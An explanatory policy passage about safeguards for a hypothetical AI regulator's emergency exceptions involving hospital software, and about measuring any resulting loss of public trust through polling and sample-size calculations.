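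If the model succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its observed success rate is 90 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. The agency should announce that range. Then, if the model fails at one hospital in four, people will have heard beforehand that this could happen.

Secrecy matters most for the flaw, because publishing it would help criminals attack hospitals that have not repaired their software. The public has to rely on the five advisers here, so their independence matters more than the size of the panel. The agency can also publish a digital fingerprint of its evidence file on the first day. This short code is calculated from the file and would almost certainly change if anyone edited it. When the agency later releases the file or shows it to the inspector, readers can use the code to check that nobody has changed the file.

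The safeguards could still lead to deaths. Twenty-four hours is a long time for an emergency room without records to wait for the advisers, and the trigger would exclude an attack on nine hospitals. The chief scientist might be tempted to stretch the count to include a tenth, so the inspector should check it.

An exception that blocks a model would need some different clauses. It would have to require evidence of a danger that the developer cannot quickly fix, and it should give the developer a hearing within about three days. Hospitals that already use the model for repairs might need to keep access when everyone else loses it. Permission to block should also expire sooner, because each extra day affects people who had no say in the decision.

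### How to detect a loss of trust

To know whether an exception had reduced trust, the agency would need polls from before it. Emergencies are unpredictable, so the agency should poll every three months. It should also poll a week, a month and six months after an exception. An independent pollster should run the surveys and set the questions and method of analysis in advance.

Each poll should also ask about a comparison agency that made no exception and serves under the same president, such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Suppose trust in the AI agency falls from 50 to 42 percent while trust in the highway agency falls from 55 to 52. The AI agency has lost 8 points, but 3 of them probably reflect a general loss of trust in government. The remaining 5 are a rough estimate of the damage from the exception, provided nothing else affected trust in either agency.

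To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 percent between two polls of different people, each poll needs about

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people.

The 0.25 is the variance of yes-or-no answers when about half of people say yes, and the 2 accounts for sampling error in both polls. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level, the 0.84 gives the 80 percent chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the size of the fall. With 1,000 people in each poll, a common size, the pollster could detect a fall of about 6 points or more with the same reliability.

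Weighting often raises the sample a real poll needs by about 40 percent (a "design effect" of 1.4), which would bring it to roughly 2,200 people.

Subtracting the comparison agency's change adds sampling error. If different people rated each agency, the pollster would need twice as many for each one, or about 3,140 before weighting. Asking the same people about both agencies takes fewer people, because those who trust one federal agency tend to trust others. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.5, the extra error cancels out and 1,570 people are again enough. Detecting a 5-point fall among Republicans alone would take a total sample of about 4,700 people if Republicans made up a third of it.

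Public polls would miss a loss of trust among the people who deal with the agency directly, so the agency should also survey hospital security staff and outside scientists, and track how many security flaws developers report voluntarily and how quickly. If trust falls and the inspector finds that the decision was sound, the agency needs to explain the decision better. If the inspector finds that officials ignored a failed test, the agency should change how it makes exceptions before it tries to regain trust.
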